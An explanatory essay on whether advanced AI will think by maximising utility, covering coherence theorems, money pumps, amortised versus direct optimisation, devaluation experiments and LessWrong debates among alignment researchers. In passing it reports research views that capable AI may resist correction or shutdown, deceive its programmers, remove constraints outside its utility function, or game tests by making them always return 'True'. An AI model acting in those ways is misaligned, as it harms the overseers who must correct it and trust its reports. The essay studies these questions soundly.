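# Will advanced AI think by maximising utility, even if its values are hidden and changing?

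## What is being claimed about how advanced AI will think?

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. An agent maximises utility when it picks the option with the highest score. Economists mostly use the idea to describe choices and take no view on what goes on in the chooser's head. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, expect a sufficiently capable AI to think this way internally, by predicting what its options lead to, scoring the results on one scale and acting on the score.

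A short statement of that view comes from a reader's comment on LessWrong, a forum where much of the alignment debate takes place. The reader was responding to Steven Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 2* (23 June 2025), which argues that AI working on the same principles as the human brain would by default pursue its goals with no concern for people. The reader wrote that smart AIs will "think in some utility-maximizing ways", and presented this as a claim about cognition, in addition to the claim that their behaviour will be coherent. The reader allowed that the machinery may at first be "quite a mess", making it very hard to tell what the AI is optimising for, and that the values may change a bit as the AI changes.

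The commenter appears to be Simon Skade, who posts as Towards_Keeperhood and did alignment research between 2022 and 2025. Skade had made much the same argument to Byrnes in a separate exchange about corrigibility (an AI's readiness to let its operators correct it or switch it off).

Coherence arguments try to show that an agent which does not act as an expected-utility maximiser leaves itself open to needless losses. The commenter granted that these arguments show only that a coherent agent will act as though it optimised a utility function, whatever algorithm it runs. Concluding that the agent also thinks this way takes an extra step. The commenter knew of no place where anyone had explained that step well, adding only that "maybe it's sorta intuitive?" Most of the dispute over the thesis is about whether anyone can justify this step.

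The commenter said more specifically that the numbers attach to whole histories of the world ("universe-trajectories"), not to the state of the world at some later date. An AI that scores only how things stand in the year 2100 has no reason to care whether its operators keep control until then, except so far as that affects 2100. A function over histories can give weight to their control at every moment, and Skade, in the exchange on corrigibility, saw nothing exotic in such a preference. But the more a utility function can range over, the less we learn from hearing that an AI has one, and without some further restriction, knowing that an AI maximises utility would give no clue to what it will do. The commenter therefore also assumed that simpler utility functions are more likely than complicated ones, because the AI has to contain some actual structure that implements the function.

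### Utility, reward, value and goals

Take a choice between a sure 4 and an even chance of 10 or 0, where the numbers are utilities. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it might bring, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × U(outcome)

The gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so an expected-utility maximiser takes it over the sure 4. If the numbers were dollars instead of utilities, a maximiser could be cautious and keep the sure $4. For example, if its utility is the square root of the money it receives, the sure $4 has a utility of 2 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.58.

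Maximising utility requires more than ranking outcomes. An agent may prefer 10 to 4 and 4 to 0 and still be unable to choose between a certain 4 and a gamble on 0 or 10, because the choice depends on how big the step from 0 to 4 is compared with the step from 4 to 10. *Consequentialist cognition* makes the same point in passing. It appears on Arbital, a site that carries much of the thinking of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it uses the term to mean doing something because one forecasts that it will lead to an outcome one prefers. Since forecasts are usually uncertain, a coherent agent needs to put numbers on outcomes as well as rank them. Utility-maximising thought is therefore consequentialist thought with a common scale for outcomes, and a sceptic can accept that advanced AI will plan in this way but doubt that it will use such a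 scale.

People often confuse utility with terms from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it does. For example, a coding agent might earn a point whenever its program passes a set of tests. The point is the *reward*, a training signal that changes the system. Partway through the job, a component called the "critic" forecasts the points still to come, and that forecast is the *value estimate*. Training teaches the critic to predict reward, as Skade (2026) explains in *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*. The agent's *goal* is whatever its plans aim at, which might be working software or just a clean test report. Byrnes mentions agents that could collect such points by replacing the tests with a line that always returns "True". A *utility function* would have to cover much more than the goal, because it would set how much a passing test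 is worth against an hour's delay or a deleted file, and so on for every other trade-off the agent could face.

A commenter on *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, another LessWrong post, sorts most of these by role. Rewards and value estimates shape the circuits inside an agent by reinforcing them, while goals are representations that the agent may use to shape its plans.

Some designs blur the line between predicting reward and evaluating plans. In the kind of system Byrnes expects, the planner judges plans using a learnt value estimate, which is a forecast of reward. This is roughly what people mean by a *learnt* utility function. Training brings the estimate closer to the reward, but the two diverge in situations unlike those in training, and an agent that invents new plans will keep encountering such situations.

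Byrnes's commenter thought that even this picture fits minds smarter than ours poorly, because imagining a scene and noticing how appealing it feels is a clumsy way to compare outcomes. People's feelings barely change when the number of lives at stake goes up a hundredfold, a bias psychologists call scope insensitivity. The commenter reported trying to correct for this with something closer to explicit expected-utility calculations. One person's introspection is weak evidence, but it suggests that the commenter expects smarter minds to rely more on such calculations.

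### Four claims under one phrase

"Advanced AI will be a utility maximiser" can mean at least four things, and arguments on the subject often slide from one to another.

The claim that an AI maximises utility can mean that its behaviour fits some utility function. Such a system is an as-if maximiser. On its own, this description rules out almost no behaviour because, as Byrnes points out in the thread, every possible sequence of actions maximises some function if there is no limit on what the function may range over.

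The claim can mean that an advanced AI will think by predicting the results of its options, scoring each result and choosing by the score. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, distinguishes this way of thinking from behaviour by comparing two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works out its move by searching ahead through the possible replies, and the other looks up the right move in a stored table. Under the normal rules, their play doesn't reveal the difference. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, but the one using the table loses to any half-competent opponent.

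The table is an amortised policy, which maps situations directly to actions without comparing options at the time of choice. Reinforcement learning can produce similar policies, and they may reliably steer the world towards some state without representing a goal internally. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* page calls this implicit goal-directedness. Arbital gives natural selection as a larger-scale example. Selection produces whole organisms that seem designed to reproduce, but it has no model of the world and did not react when humans started using birth control.

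A utility maximiser's values don't have to be fixed, though people who use the term may assume they are. An AI could score all its options on one scale today and on a somewhat different scale next month, and be maximising utility both times. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to keep changing its own weights as it figures things out, so that "it becomes a different AGI as you run it". It is harder to say whether a maximiser would accept changes to its own values.

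The claim that advanced AI will maximise utility also doesn't require that anyone could inspect the system and read its values, though a speaker may be assuming this. A scoring rule spread across billions of weights is still a scoring rule. But hidden values make the claim harder to test. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper on this difficulty, proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish the mere appearance of goals from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about them.

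Byrnes's commenter claims that advanced AI will think by maximising utility, largely assumes that it will behave coherently, and explicitly concedes that its values may change and may not be readable. The thesis is therefore not refuted by an AI's values drifting during training, or by nobody having found a utility function in its weights. It would be a serious problem for the thesis if very capable systems handled new situations without comparing scored options at all, or if they compared options on several scales that never combined into one.

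The claim that advanced AI will think in "some" utility-maximising ways is loose. It would be true even of an AI that ran on habit and calculated expected utility once a year. The stronger claim worth arguing about is that advanced AI will make its important decisions by calculating expected utility, especially in unfamiliar situations where habit is little help.

### Who leans which way

Yudkowsky is the obvious person to associate with the thesis, and the commenter claimed to be stating Yudkowsky's view too, but the thread contains a long dispute about what that view is. Byrnes had written that Yudkowsky and some others seem to expect a superintelligent AI to behave, at least by default, as a pure consequentialist, by which Byrnes means an agent whose every preference is about how the world is after the action is over. A participant addressed as Jeremy, apparently the alignment researcher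 Jeremy Gillen, objected that none of the passages Byrnes linked to shows this. The commenter added that Yudkowsky uses "consequentialism" more loosely, to mean the need for some kind of search to solve new problems. Byrnes was not persuaded but added a caveat to the essay.

Yudkowsky has plainly argued that coherence and utility are linked. The outline of the talk *AI Alignment*, on MIRI's site, has the heading "Coherent decisions imply a utility function", which is a claim about decisions. Arbital has something closer to a claim about thought, the worry that consequentialism may be to some extent a default result of optimising anything hard enough.

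Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leans towards the same view. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces parts of the book's online resources, including one with a heading to the effect that intelligence usually implies incorrigibility. This is a related claim, that smart AIs will usually resist correction, and one could hold it without accepting the full thesis about how they will think.

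Gillen takes this side, with some reservations. Gillen argues that coherence arguments apply only after other considerations have narrowed down what an advanced AI's goals could be about. For Gillen, the main ones are that the AI has to be useful and has to cope with a very wide range of obstacles. Gillen also agrees with Byrnes that advanced AI will probably have mixed preferences, only some of which are about the future state of the world.

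Byrnes only partly opposes this view. Byrnes told the commenter that they already agreed on most of the comment, but that "desires" would be a better term than "utility function" in most places. Byrnes also thinks a superintelligence could keep other kinds of preference alongside consequentialist ones. Shah doubts that coherence arguments show that advanced AI will behave in a goal-directed way, let alone that it will think in a particular way. The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants to train agents to have no preference between futures of different lengths, so that they have no reason to delay their own shutdown. Within that limit, the agents would still maximise expected utility.

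Shard theorists are further from the view that advanced AI will think by maximising utility. They think training gives a network many drives, or "shards", each active only in some situations. Richard Ngo writes in *ricraz's Shortform* that they set out to rebut the picture of the rational expected-utility maximiser. He does not rate the result highly, and thinks it mostly reframes how machine-learning researchers already see neural networks.

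### Why it matters for predicting and correcting an AI

Shah observes that saying an agent is pursuing a goal is a way of predicting what it will do in situations nobody has seen it in. Arbital gives the example of a very strong chess program. A weaker player can hardly guess its next move but can be quite sure that it will win. That forecast depends on knowing the program's goal. If an AI maximises utility but nobody can read its values, only generic forecasts are possible, such as that it will resist being shut off or deceive its programmers where it can, since those actions help with many different goals. If an AI acts on habits or drives tied to particular contexts, even generic forecasts become less reliable, and its record in similar situations is a better guide for as long as the situations stay similar.

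The thesis also affects where safety measures have to go. In the exchange on corrigibility, Skade argues that a powerful enough optimiser will find a way to evade or remove any constraint that is not part of what it optimises, so the wish to stay correctable has to be in the utility function. Byrnes replies that an AI could sincerely prefer to stay correctable and use its full intelligence to satisfy that preference. If Skade is right, developers who train good behaviour into an AI one rule at a time are adding constraints that it will later have the reason and the ability to remove.

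## What would make the thinking itself utility-maximising?

Two systems can make the same choices in different ways, as Shah's two noughts-and-crosses programs do, so a claim about thinking needs a test that looks past the choices. One usable test breaks the calculation of expected utility into parts. A system's thinking is utility-maximising to the degree that the system:

1. predicts the results of several options
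2. scores those results on one common scale
3. weights the scores by probability
4. chooses an option because of its score
5. uses the same scale across situations

Some of these can hold without the others. A weather model predicts but doesn't score anything. A reinforcement-learning system can score each action from past rewards without predicting what the action will lead to. An agent can also predict and score but ignore probability. For example, an agent that judged each option by its worst result would take the sure 4 in the earlier choice over an even chance of 10 or 0. But a system without scores has nothing to weight by probability, to base choices on, or to carry from one situation to the next.

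For a machine to choose an option because of its score, the score must cause the choice. Suppose a manager decides to build a factory and then orders a cost-benefit analysis, which comes out in favour. The analysis involves predicting, scoring and weighting outcomes, but the manager would have built the factory even if the result had been unfavourable. We could test whether a machine's scores cause its choices by altering a score and seeing whether the choice changes.

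The condition about situations is the easiest to overlook. A system might rate chess moves on one scale and investments on another, with no way to weigh winning a game against making money. It would maximise utility within each task without having one utility function that covers both.

### Five designs

| Design | Predicts results | One scale | Weights by probability | Chooses by score | Same scale everywhere |
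|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper mind with explicit search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planner with a learnt evaluator | Yes | Yes | Roughly | Yes | If the evaluator is consistent |
| Amortised policy | No | No | No | No | No |
| Bundle of context-bound drives | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Within a drive | No |
| Lookup table | No | No | No | No | No |

A *wrapper mind* is a mind whose abilities all serve one fixed goal that nothing inside it can revise, however many facts and skills it learns. The ideal case is AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, giving shorter programs more weight. It works out the average total reward that each course of action would bring, then takes the first step of the best one, which is more computation than any real computer could do.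 A mind can meet all five conditions without being a wrapper mind, because none of them requires its goal to stay fixed forever. So even if advanced AI won't be a wrapper mind, it could still think by maximising utility.

Like AIXI, a planner with a learnt evaluator uses one part to predict the results of its options and another to score them, but both parts can make mistakes. It might imagine two or three likely results of each option and ignore the rest, which is a crude way of weighting by probability. Its evaluator might score a deleted file as a disaster in one project and as tidying up in another, although the projects don't differ in any relevant way. Being a utility maximiser is a matter of degree, and this planner comes closer than any other realistic design.

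An amortised policy and a lookup table fail every condition at the time of choice, even if their builders did a lot of maximising beforehand. In a situation nobody prepared them for, the table has no entry, while the policy still produces an action by extrapolating from its training.

The bundle of drives is the hardest to classify, because the answer depends more on how the system settles conflicts between drives than on how many it has. If each drive takes over in its own kind of situation, the system has no common scale for comparing options. But the drives might all score the same imagined plans, positively or negatively, and the system might add up the scores. Together, the drives would then form an evaluator, and the bundle would be a planner of the kind just described.

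### Direct and amortised optimisation

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post Beren Millidge wrote while at the AI start-up Conjecture, makes the contrast between planners and policies more precise. A *direct* optimiser computes the best response to each new situation as it arises. An *amortised* optimiser has learnt from many solved examples how to go straight from a problem to an answer. The learning takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes little, so the initial computation is spread over many uses.

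Millidge writes the formulas for a special case in Bayesian statistics, and readers noticed that the original version maximised a quantity it should have minimised. In a plainer notation, close to one that a reader suggested, they are:

Direct: y*(x) = argmin over y of L(x, y)

Amortised: φ* = argmin over φ of E[ℓ(y, f_φ(x))], and then ŷ(x) = f_φ*(x)

x is a problem, y is an answer, L measures how bad the answer is, and "argmin" means the value that makes a quantity smallest. In the amortised case, f_φ is a network with adjustable weights φ, E is an average over problems with known good answers, and ℓ measures how far the network's answer is from the known one. A direct optimiser minimises L when it chooses an answer, whereas an amortised optimiser has already been trained to minimise the distance between its answers and the examples. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would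 find the best solution, while an amortised one would form the best possible estimate of what the solutions in its data look like.

An expected-utility maximiser is a direct optimiser for which y is an action and L is minus the action's expected utility, but not all direct optimisers are like this. One reader of the post compared two ways of using a reward model, which is a network that scores a language model's answers. Developers can train the language model to give answers that score well, which is amortised optimisation. Or they can leave the language model unchanged, generate many answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, which is direct optimisation. The direct method chooses answers by their scores, but it doesn't have to predict what would happen if somebody acted on them.

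Millidge expects real systems to mix the two kinds of optimisation and rely mostly on the amortised kind, but is "highly uncertain" about this. Search takes a lot of computation, and it works badly when there are very many possible actions or when chance and hidden information play a large part. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo already combine the two, using a learnt policy to pick out promising moves and a learnt value estimate to avoid searching to the end of the game. People also seem to mix them, acting automatically in familiar situations and planning when a problem is new and they have the energy. Millidge argues in *AGI will have learnt utility functions* that the evaluator in such a system would also have to be learnt.

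The mixture matters for safety because a direct optimiser with enough computing power can act unlike anything it did before, while an amortised one tends to stay near its past behaviour. Millidge reads shard theory as a bet that advanced AI will be mostly amortised. Several readers found the Conjecture post too reassuring, since training an amortised system may produce a direct optimiser inside it. Millidge accepted that this could happen but thought it would be hard to fit a powerful search into a network's single, fixed-length pass from input to output. One reader answered that nobody knows what architecture a search needs. Millidge also recognised that a search could run over many passes if the network could leave itself notes. Language models that reason at length in writing before they answer can now do this.

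### Taking the value out of an outcome

Suppose an agent repeats an action that earns it food. A tester can find out whether it acts because it expects and wants the food by making the food worthless and seeing what the agent does before it can learn from the change. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* gives a simple formal version in which an agent presses a lever, goes to a tray and gets food worth 1. The food then becomes poisonous and is worth −1. We add the assumptions that pressing produces food nine times in ten and that the effort of pressing is worth −0.1.

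Three designs can learn this task equally well:

- **The planner** predicts food and scores it. Pressing is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.8 and doing nothing is worth 0, so it presses.
- **The amortised policy** has only a strength attached to the routine of pressing and going to the tray. The strength has settled at the routine's average payoff, 0.8, and the agent carries on with the routine as long as the strength is above zero.
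- **The bundle** has one drive that makes it press when it sees the lever and another that draws it to the smell of food.

The three agents behave the same way during training. The tester then gives each agent the food somewhere else, lets it fall ill, and returns it to the lever with the food supply switched off. The planner works out that pressing is worth 0.9 × (−1) − 0.1 = −1 and never presses. The amortised policy has had no bad experience of its routine, so it starts again at a strength of 0.8. Each round now has a payoff of −0.1 because no food arrives. If each round moves the strength a tenth of the way towards that payoff, the agent goes through the routine 21 more times before it stops. The bundle also presses, because the sight of the lever still sets off the first drive, but it stays away from the tray because the smell now repels it.

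Passing this test is good evidence that an agent predicts results and that its choice depends on how it evaluates them. It is weak evidence of a common scale, since an agent with a flat rule against working for anything disgusting would also pass. Testing for a common scale would require varying the amounts and the odds and offering trades between different goods. Failing the test is also ambiguous, because a planner that looked ahead only as far as the lever press, and used an old value estimate for what came after, would keep pressing. Game-playing programs commonly use this kind of shortcut.

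The model for such tests is an experiment with rats. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them a second type regardless of what they did. They then taught some of the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and the others an aversion to the free food. When the rats were given the lever again, but no food, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others. The comparison between groups was needed because the illness used to create the aversions might make any rat sluggish, and a later check confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The test was run without food because the rats could otherwise have learnt during it that pressing now produced food they disliked.

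Later experiments found that after long training, rats often keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want, which psychologists call a habit. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026) reports the same finding in 27 mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. The researchers tested the mice after letting them drink their fill of either the flavour they had been working for or the other one. Mice with two days on the final training schedule pressed less when they had filled up on the flavour they had been working for, while mice with seven days pressed about as much in both cases. In a further test, the drink arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed, which restarted the wait. The heavily trained mice pressed more and so got less to drink. But when the researchers quietened a brain region involved in habits, heavily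 trained mice became sensitive to the drink's value again. They had presumably kept the ability to act on what they knew about the lever, and habit had been overriding it.

*Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* describes a similar effect in simulated agents that learnt to head for one exit and then had their goal switched to another. Agents with less training changed course sooner. The same design can therefore behave like a planner early in training and more like a policy later.

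Practice does not always have this effect. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 training sessions still pressed less for it when they drank some beforehand. The effect is also hard to produce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts. In one, volunteers pressed pedals to avoid electric shocks, and the researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. Volunteers who had practised 33 times with each signal were no more likely to keep pressing needlessly than those who had practised twice.

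Some of what looks like habit may be a fault in the test. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, point out that a volunteer who is full of crisps may still want to win some for later. They used money instead of food and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss, and most of their 107 participants then responded sensibly. Those who carried on were more often people for whom the devaluation had not fully worked, or who had misunderstood the instructions. Anyone who ran the test on an AI would face the same difficulty, because telling a model that a result no longer counts does not ensure that the model stops valuing it.

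### Is utility a real quantity or a summary of choices?

These experiments assume that an animal's valuation of food is real and helps cause its behaviour. Whether to treat utility the same way is an old dispute in economics. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call the two sides behaviourists and mentalists. Behaviourists think a person's utility function only redescribes the pattern of that person's choices. Mentalists think preferences and beliefs are as real as electrons, which nobody observes directly either.

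Dietrich and List defend mentalism by appealing to ordinary scientific practice. Scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories need, unless they have separate grounds for doubting those theories. The best theories of economic choice contain functions that play the roles of preference and belief, so economists should accept that preferences and beliefs exist. Even if choices were the only evidence for such a theory, it could still be about more than choices, just as palaeobiologists use fossils to learn about creatures that were once alive.

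In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest who likes large apples takes the medium one when the bowl holds a large, a medium and a small one. When it holds only a medium and a small one, the guest takes the small one. No single ranking of the apples fits both choices. The guest might have a preference that covers both the apple and how it looks to take it, or might be following a rule of politeness. Both explanations fit these choices, but they can lead to different predictions elsewhere, such as what the guest would do with nobody watching.

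Mentalism of this kind supports the thesis about AI less than it may seem to. Dietrich and List are realists about preferences, but they reject the "maximization dogma", the demand that every explanation of choice take the form of maximising a single function. They treat whether anyone maximises as a question for research. They also identify mental states largely by the role they play, so a person could really have preferences without any step-by-step calculation in the brain. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* objects that if playing the right role is all there is to having a preference, then claims about preferences are just claims about which inputs produce which outputs. Dietrich and List borrow a distinction between *paramorphic* models, which get the choices right, and *homeomorphic* models, which also match the process that produces them. The thesis makes the more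 demanding claim that expected-utility theory will be, at least roughly, a homeomorphic model of advanced AI.

The thesis seems to claim more than that an AI behaves as if it maximised something, because three agents with identical records can behave differently as soon as the food goes bad. A strict behaviourist would disagree, replying that this difference is itself behaviour and that a full enough description of what each agent would do in every possible situation would capture it. But nobody ever has that description for a new AI, and knowing how it makes decisions is one of the few ways to guess the missing parts.

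Philosophers have not settled whether the preferences in decision theory are mental states (the mentalist reading) or patterns of choice (the behaviourist reading). *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* (Thoma 2021) argues that even those who want psychological explanations should follow economists in understanding preference in terms of choice. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) finds that recent defences of the choice-based view fail. *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha 2015) holds that the mentalist reading is better for describing agents, but that the behaviourist one is indispensable for saying how they ought to choose. Coherence arguments are about how an agent ought to choose, while the thesis describes how a future AI will think, so on Okasha's view "utility" means something different in each.

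Even a convinced mentalist has to decide which features of the mathematics are supposed to be real. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out that if someone's preferences fit expected utility with ordinary probabilities, they also fit a different rule with degrees of belief that are not probabilities. The philosopher Edward Elliott works through Zynda's example in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. He replaces each probability p with c = 9p + 1, so that beliefs run from 1 to 10, and scores each option by adding up c × U − U over its possible results, where U is a result's utility. An even chance of 10 or 0 then scores 5.5 × 10 − 10 = 45, and a sure 4 scores 10 × 4 − 4 = 36. The gamble still wins, as it did by 5 to 4 under expected utility, because every option scores nine times its expected utility.

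Elliott regards this as the same psychology in a different notation, like measuring temperature in Fahrenheit. Other rewritings change how likely the agent thinks an outcome is. Suppose the gamble pays 10 on heads. An agent might think that heads has only one chance in ten but care five times as much about whatever it gets on heads, and correspondingly less about what it gets on tails. It would value the gamble at 0.1 × 50 = 5 and the sure 4 at 4, and would make all the same choices as an agent that thought the coin was fair. A behaviourist sees no difference between the two agents, but Elliott thinks they have different minds because they disagree about the coin.

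On Elliott's view, an AI could satisfy the condition about probability without representing chances as numbers between 0 and 1. Anyone looking for a network's probabilities would have to look for quantities that combine with values in the right way, on whatever scale the network uses.

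## What do coherence arguments prove, and why do they stop at behaviour?

Coherence arguments are attempts to predict an advanced AI's choices without looking inside it. They combine a mathematical theorem, which gives the exact conditions under which preferences fit expected utility, with examples of the losses an agent can suffer when its preferences don't fit. Nobody disputes the theorem, but people disagree about whether the losses are unavoidable, whether an AI would bother to avoid them, and what the agent's preferences are about.

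### The theorem and its four axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem in the 1940s. It is about *lotteries*, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. (A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome.) A ≻ B means that the agent prefers lottery A to lottery B, and A ≽ B means that it prefers A or is indifferent between the two. The expression pA + (1 − p)C stands for a lottery that gives A with probability p and otherwise gives C. The agent's preferences have to satisfy four axioms, in which p and q always lie strictly between 0 and 1:

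- *Completeness*: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as equals.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Independence*: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every C and p. Adding the same chance of something else to both sides doesn't change the ranking.
- *Continuity*: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are a p and a q for which pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. No outcome is so bad that the agent refuses even the tiniest risk of it, or so good that the agent gives up a decent alternative for even the tiniest chance of it.

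The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B.

The numbers come from the agent's attitude to gambles. The worst prize gets a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The utility of anything in between is the chance of the best prize that the agent would accept as a fair exchange for it. The cautious agent described earlier, whose utility was the square root of its money, is indifferent between a sure $4 and a 63% chance of $10 (with nothing otherwise), so its utility for $4 is 0.63 on a scale from $0 to $10. The theorem derives these numbers from the agent's preferences, but it doesn't show that the agent used the numbers to form those preferences.

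### Money pumps

The theorem gives no reason to expect any particular agent to satisfy the axioms. Money pumps are supposed to provide one. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent each time to trade up. Starting with A, it pays a trader one cent to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again but is three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

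Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) tells this story about pizza toppings and extends it to uncertain choices. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. If you offer them 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails in exchange for one apple, they value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept and are certain to lose 0.2 apples. The weights an agent puts on outcomes should therefore add up to 1, as probabilities do.

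Yudkowsky's most elaborate pump is aimed at people who violate independence. It uses a version of a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Second choice | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

Most people prefer a certain $1m to a 90% chance of $5m, but prefer a 45% chance of $5m to a 50% chance of $1m. No utility function allows both preferences. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first requires U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m), and the second requires 0.5 × U($1m) < 0.45 × U($5m), which is the reverse inequality with both sides halved. The second choice is the first with a coin toss added before it, where heads means getting nothing.

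To extract money from the player, Yudkowsky introduces a switch that selects option A or B and starts at A. Before a coin toss, the player faces the second choice and pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin comes up tails, the player then faces the first choice and pays another cent to move the switch back to A. Leaving the switch at A would have given the player the same lottery for two cents less.

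Yudkowsky presents these examples as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and leaves the proof to others. He also concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But if a machine is much smarter than we are, we may be unable to spot where it falls short, and it will look coherent to us.

Applied to AI, the argument has two premises. The first is that an agent whose choices don't fit expected utility will in some situations follow a *dominated strategy*, one where another available strategy would have left it better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none. The second is that a sufficiently advanced AI won't follow dominated strategies. It follows that such an AI will choose as if it maximised expected utility. This conclusion is useful only if it also rules out some behaviour.

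### Any behaviour fits some utility function

On its own, the conclusion rules out nothing, as Byrnes told the commenter. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows why by imagining a robot that does nothing except twitch. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

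The robot gets the maximum score at every step, so it is a perfect utility maximiser. Nobody can pump money out of it, because it responds to every offer by twitching. The same argument applies to an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A", or one that follows a long list of random instructions.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an agent that loses three cents by paying to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple. The agent's preferences could be odd but consistent if it prefers a banana to an apple at the time of the first trade, a carrot to a banana at the second, and an apple to a carrot at the third.

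Whether the agent that paid three cents made a mistake therefore depends on what it cares about, and a money pump shows a loss only once that is settled. If the agent cares only about the fruit and money it has at the end, it wasted three cents. If it cares about whole histories, it may have valued the trading itself enough to pay three cents for it. If it cares about its own acts, it may want to accept every offer, which it did all three times.

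The axioms place real constraints on behaviour if preferences are always about the state of the world at some later time, but this restriction excludes too much. An agent that wants its operators to stay in control at every moment has a preference about histories, as Skade pointed out, and so does anyone who wants to keep a promise. However, if outcomes can be whole histories and nothing is left to chance, the axioms require little more than transitivity. An observer can hardly detect a violation of transitivity, because the agent lives through only one history.

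Some defenders reply that the argument was meant to show how an agent with goals must handle trade-offs and uncertainty, not to prove that an AI will have goals. Shah's objection doesn't refute this version, because it targets the inference from intelligence alone to goals. Shah agrees that nobody would set out to build a superintelligent twitching robot, but that is a fact about what people want to build, and it doesn't follow from any theorem about preferences.

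To supply the missing fact, Gillen argues that a useful AI must care at least partly about results, because it has to deal with obstacles. A company that wants a factory built needs an AI that will notice if a supplier goes bankrupt and find another. An AI that cares only about its own movements would be no use. Training that scores results also favours AIs that care about them, since an agent that spends its budget on round trips will score badly.

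These are good reasons to expect advanced AI to have preferences about outcomes, though it may also have the other kinds of preference that Byrnes expects. They also account for most of what we can predict about its behaviour. Once we know that an AI wants the factory built, assuming coherence lets us also predict that it will trade off cost against delay at a consistent rate, which adds fairly little. Bales similarly suspects that by the time we know enough about an AI's goals for the expected-utility model to be informative, we may learn more from the goals than from the model.

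### Must an advanced AI be able to rank everything?

Even if an AI cares about outcomes, it might be unable to rank some of them. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, posting as EJT, 2023) argues that this is enough to defeat the first premise. None of the theorems Thornley looked up shows that every agent who can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, though writers on AI safety have often said that they do.

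The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve losses. Neither does the statistician Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. *Dutch book* arguments, like the one about the coin above, do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The most promising candidate is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky calls the real argument in his essay. It shows, roughly, that a policy avoids being dominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that they have to be.

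Completeness is a substantive requirement, even though an agent offered two things must do something. Thornley distinguishes two ways to lack a preference, and completeness allows the first but forbids the second. The first is *indifference*, which any small improvement breaks. If two pots each contain $10, you have no preference between them, but if someone adds a dollar to one, you will want that one. The second is a *preferential gap*, which can survive a small improvement. You may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg.

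The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with gaps in their preferences. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has a gap between B and each of them. At the first step it can take A or go on. If it goes on, it can take A− or B. It doesn't prefer A to B, so it may go on, and it doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may then take A−. It ends up with the egg minus a dollar when it could have had the egg.

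But the agent's preferences never force it down this path. Thornley proposes a policy that avoids it, which is never to choose an option the agent likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent with this policy can take A at the start, or go on and take B. It never takes A−, because it has already turned down A.

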